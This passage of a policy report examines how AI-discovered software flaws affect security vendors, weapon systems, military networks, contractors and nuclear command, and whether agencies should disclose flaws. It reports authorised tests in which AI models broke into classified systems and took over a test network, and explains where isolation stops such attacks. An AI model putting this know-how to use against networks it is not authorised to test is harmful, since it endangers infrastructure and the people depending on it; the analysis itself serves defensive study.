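If the benign reading is right, customers will depend less on security companies and more on the makers of AI models. Those models can suddenly become unavailable, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did when they were shut down in June 2026.

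### How far the industry's strengths help

Security companies can respond faster than almost any bank or utility. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, and it could use the same channel to send protection against a new exploit to millions of machines. The industry also employs many of the people best able to notice an unfamiliar attack. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and then alerted SolarWinds. The campaign became known because one of its victims was unusually skilled, but by then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years.

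Early access to frontier models should help security companies most with their own code. The mistake in Falcon was a memory error, which is the kind of flaw models find most reliably, and a thorough search might have caught it before July 2024. One repair by a large security company protects all its customers, so such searches are probably among the best uses of a scarce model.

These strengths help much less when a firewall's owner has not patched it, and they do not remove the danger that comes from one company being able to change millions of machines at once. Customers can limit that danger at modest cost. A bank with a main payment server and a backup could delay routine security updates on the backup by a day, or protect it with a different company's product. The backup would be slightly more exposed to new attacks, but a bad update would be much less likely to stop both servers.

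## How exposed defence systems are

Armed forces buy much of their software from the same companies as everyone else. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has observed that, as a result, military cyber problems increasingly resemble commercial ones. But a missile launcher is harder for an attacker to reach than an office laptop, and also harder to patch. Exposure therefore depends on which system an attacker targets.

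| Target | Main protection | Main weakness | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon systems | Little direct contact with the internet, unusual software | Basic security mistakes, slow patching | Summaries of secret tests |
| Military networks | Separate classified networks, specialist defenders | Old equipment | Test summaries and officials' remarks |
| Contractors | Varies from firm to firm | Ordinary office systems connected to the internet | Known thefts |
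| Civilian power, telecoms and transport | Backup generators, alternative routes | Owners outside military control | Known intrusions and a wartime attack |

Secrecy limits the evidence most for weapons. The public can learn how often testers find serious flaws, but rarely what the flaws are or which weapons have them. No one has published a test of a frontier model against a weapon system. Claims about what AI could do to weapons are therefore inferred from tests by human teams and from AI's results on civilian software.

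### What testers did to weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the fullest public account of how exposed defence systems are. It reviewed Pentagon reports on tests from 2012 to 2017, in which military teams attacked weapons still under development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could stop the weapon from carrying out its mission.

A two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords that nobody had changed. Operators often failed to notice the intrusions, and one team worked undetected for weeks. When another team restarted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

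Some officials responsible for the weapons thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers had information an enemy would not have. The test organisations replied that an enemy could spend months or years learning the same things, while one test team had only 41 hours. That is a good reply if the enemy is a major power, but less so if it is a criminal gang. The makers may also have fixed some of the flaws before delivering the weapons.

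The testers mostly used simple tools, so an attacker would not have needed AI to repeat their work. AI could help more against a weapon whose owner had fixed the basic mistakes, but Mythos found the flaws it is best known for by reading a program's source code and running the program. To study a missile this way, an enemy would normally have to steal its code or capture the hardware. AI is most likely to add to the danger through the commercial and open-source components that many weapons contain, because these are easier to study.

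In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon was testing more, but that contracts for three of the five programmes GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when they were signed.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand enemy threats, and another two partly so. The failures were mainly due to cyber weaknesses. Only 30% of systems passed in the previous nine years. This may be progress, but if the true pass rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight.

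If DOT&E reports fewer flaws in the next few years, reduced oversight may be the reason. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how many weapons DOT&E can oversee and how closely. The remaining staff often cover weapons outside their expertise, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented problems, but did not identify a case.

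### What isolation prevents

Weapons with no direct internet connection still take in data through radio and radar receivers, maintenance equipment and links to other military networks. Several officials nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because they were not directly connected to the internet. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably entered an Iranian uranium plant on USB drives and damaged about a thousand centrifuges there.

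DOT&E found in 2023 that fairly simple radio attacks had critically disrupted missions in its tests. In fiscal year 2025, it sponsored nine attempts to physically enter secure military sites. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would have let them attack the computer networks.

Isolation still provides a lot of protection against AI-assisted attacks. Attackers running a campaign like those with ARTEX cannot scan a warship's internal network from the internet. The models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network relied on trying things, seeing what happened and repairing their tools. Malicious software that arrives on a USB drive usually has to work without this feedback. Isolation therefore removes much of the advantage that AI gives a hurried attacker, but less of the advantage that a patient intelligence service already has.

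### Why certification slows repair

Isolation also delays patches, because somebody has to carry them in. Certification delays them further, because a fault that would only annoy the users of an email program could crash an aircraft. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days but could need months to test them fully.

Some weapons can receive updates only at particular locations. Suppose a ship can receive updates only in port, a patch for its software takes three months to test, and the ship leaves on a six-month deployment the day before the patch is approved. The flaw stays open for nine months, and if the software is also sold to civilians, an attacker can study the patch in the meantime.

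For many weapons, skipping tests to patch software faster would be worse than patching slowly, since one bad update could ground a whole fleet. The Pentagon has begun to emphasise designs that keep a weapon's essential functions working during an attack. Such designs are probably a better answer than faster patching, but they mainly help new weapons, and armed forces keep old ones for decades.

### Military networks and the use of frontier models

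The Pentagon's networks are more like a large company's. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports this warning from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands their defence. He called the complexity of the ways an enemy could use AI agents "mind-boggling". DOT&E wrote in its review of 2022 that years of assessments supported the assumption that enemies had already breached military networks. In DOT&E's 2025 campaigns, teams playing the enemy used access to one regional command's network to prepare attacks on others.

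American agencies began using Mythos on their own systems soon after its release. By April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American ones, was using it to search its networks for flaws, according to Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's ‘Mythos' despite Pentagon ban?* (2026). The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how it could use the company's models, and Anthropic had sued. CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to offer similar models soon.

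In June the NSA's chief said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours", according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that this was an authorised test, not an outside breach.

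This is the most alarming public claim about AI and military networks, and among the hardest to check, because it is unclear which systems Mythos attacked, what access it started with, whether anyone tried to stop it, and what counted as breaking in. If the testers placed the model inside the classified networks, the result is better evidence of what an intruder could do there than of how easily one could enter. That would still be bad news, because classified networks rely heavily on keeping intruders out.

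The public reports describe only defensive uses of the models. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has probably considered using the models for that too, but this is an inference.

### Contractors and civilian suppliers

Contractors write much of the software in weapons and store the designs, often on ordinary office computers. In 2016 an intruder stole about 30 gigabytes of data from an Australian engineering firm with some 50 employees, including unclassified information about the F-35 fighter. The firm had one person working on IT, and the intruder got in through a year-old flaw. AI now makes it much easier to search thousands of small firms for similar flaws.

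A theft of this kind doesn't disable a weapon, but the stolen code could give an enemy's AI model material it would otherwise lack for studying one. Contractors with poor security may therefore undo some of the protection that unusual software provides.

The military may not know how exposed its contractors are. A 2014 Senate inquiry found that hackers linked to China had broken into contractors of the US military's transport command about 20 times in a year, and that the command had known of only two of the break-ins. In one weapon test that GAO studied, the weapon used its maker's company network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) shares information about vulnerabilities, and new contract rules have been phasing in security assessments since November 2025. Both should help, though a firm that passes an assessment may still be unable to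 patch within hours.

Armed forces also depend on civilian electricity, telecoms, ports and railways. GAO (2025) cites US agencies' assessment that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is trying to get into civilian infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a major crisis or war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Accounts differ on how much it hampered the Ukrainian army, which had other means of communication.

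Important bases have generators and their own radio links, so a civilian outage is more likely to delay forces than to disarm them. Even a few days' delay could matter a great deal at the start of a war. Of the four targets, contractors and civilian services look the most exposed to AI-discovered flaws, because they run the most common software and are the easiest to reach.

### Nuclear command and early warning

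A nuclear state needs satellites and radars to detect an attack, and computers and radio links to send orders to its forces. There is almost no public evidence about flaws in these systems. DOT&E reports that the defenders of American nuclear command networks got measurably better at combining data from different sensors in a 2025 exercise, but it does not report how often the attackers succeeded.

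Most analysts worry more about what governments might do when they no longer trust their own systems than about a hacker launching a missile. A government that finds a serious flaw in its command network may fear that it could not retaliate after a surprise attack. It might then allow more officers to order a launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Either change makes an accidental war more likely. AI could cause this doubt without any enemy involvement, for example if a government's own test went as badly as the NSA's reportedly did.

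Espionage is the other concern, because spying on a network begins in much the same way as sabotaging it. A state that finds an intruder may not know which is intended, and the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the resulting mistrust the "cybersecurity dilemma". James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, points out that some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an intrusion aimed at conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

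Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is preparing an attack. A rival preparing an attack would certainly break into the government's early-warning network, while a peaceful rival would do so half the time, just to spy. Discovering an intruder should raise the government's estimate from 1% to about 2%. In a crisis, the same discovery might raise it from 20% to 33%. If AI makes spying so easy that peaceful rivals break in 90% of the time, the estimate rises only from 20% to about 22%. Each intrusion is then less alarming, but a frightened government has more of them to misread.

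There are three main replies:

- Redundancy: satellites and radars can check each other, and submarines could retaliate even if systems on land failed. This works less well if the backups share software.
- Human checks: in 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a huge Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. But such checks need accurate information from somewhere, and enough time.
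- Separate networks: nuclear systems are isolated and often very old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one command system until 2019. Modern replacements will be easier to maintain but may contain more of the software that AI models know well.

Together, these factors make a cyberattack alone very unlikely to start a nuclear war. The danger is greatest during a crisis, when leaders have little time and expect the worst. The claim that AI increases this danger is plausible but rests entirely on inference.

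### Reporting flaws or keeping them

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software can report it for repair or keep it for spying and attack. In the United States, several agencies decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had reviewed in earlier years, but did not publish how many it kept.

A government that knows of a secret software flaw can use it to discover an enemy's plans or switch off its air defences without bombing them. Its rivals may also keep the flaws they find secret. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so its spies may learn of them early. The ESRB notes that NATO, China and Russia all recognise cyberspace as a domain of warfare, so none of them is likely to give up such weapons unless the others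 do too.

But an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own country exposed, and the secret can leak. For more than five years, the NSA had reportedly used a Windows flaw that later helped NotPetya spread. Microsoft patched it in March 2017, and a month later an unknown group published the NSA's exploit.

AI strengthens the case for reporting flaws rather than keeping them secret, because it makes others more likely to find the same ones. A RAND study from 2017 estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, 75% would still be secret after five years. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, only 3% would. An agency with a good AI model could easily find new flaws to replace those that others discovered, but its own country would be exposed to each new flaw while the agency kept it secret.

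A committee that discloses a few dozen flaws a year cannot debate thousands individually, so it needs a default rule. Reporting now seems clearly better for flaws in operating systems and popular libraries, since the country's own banks, power companies and weapons depend on them. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a flaw in a radar that only an enemy uses, because reporting it would protect nobody at home.
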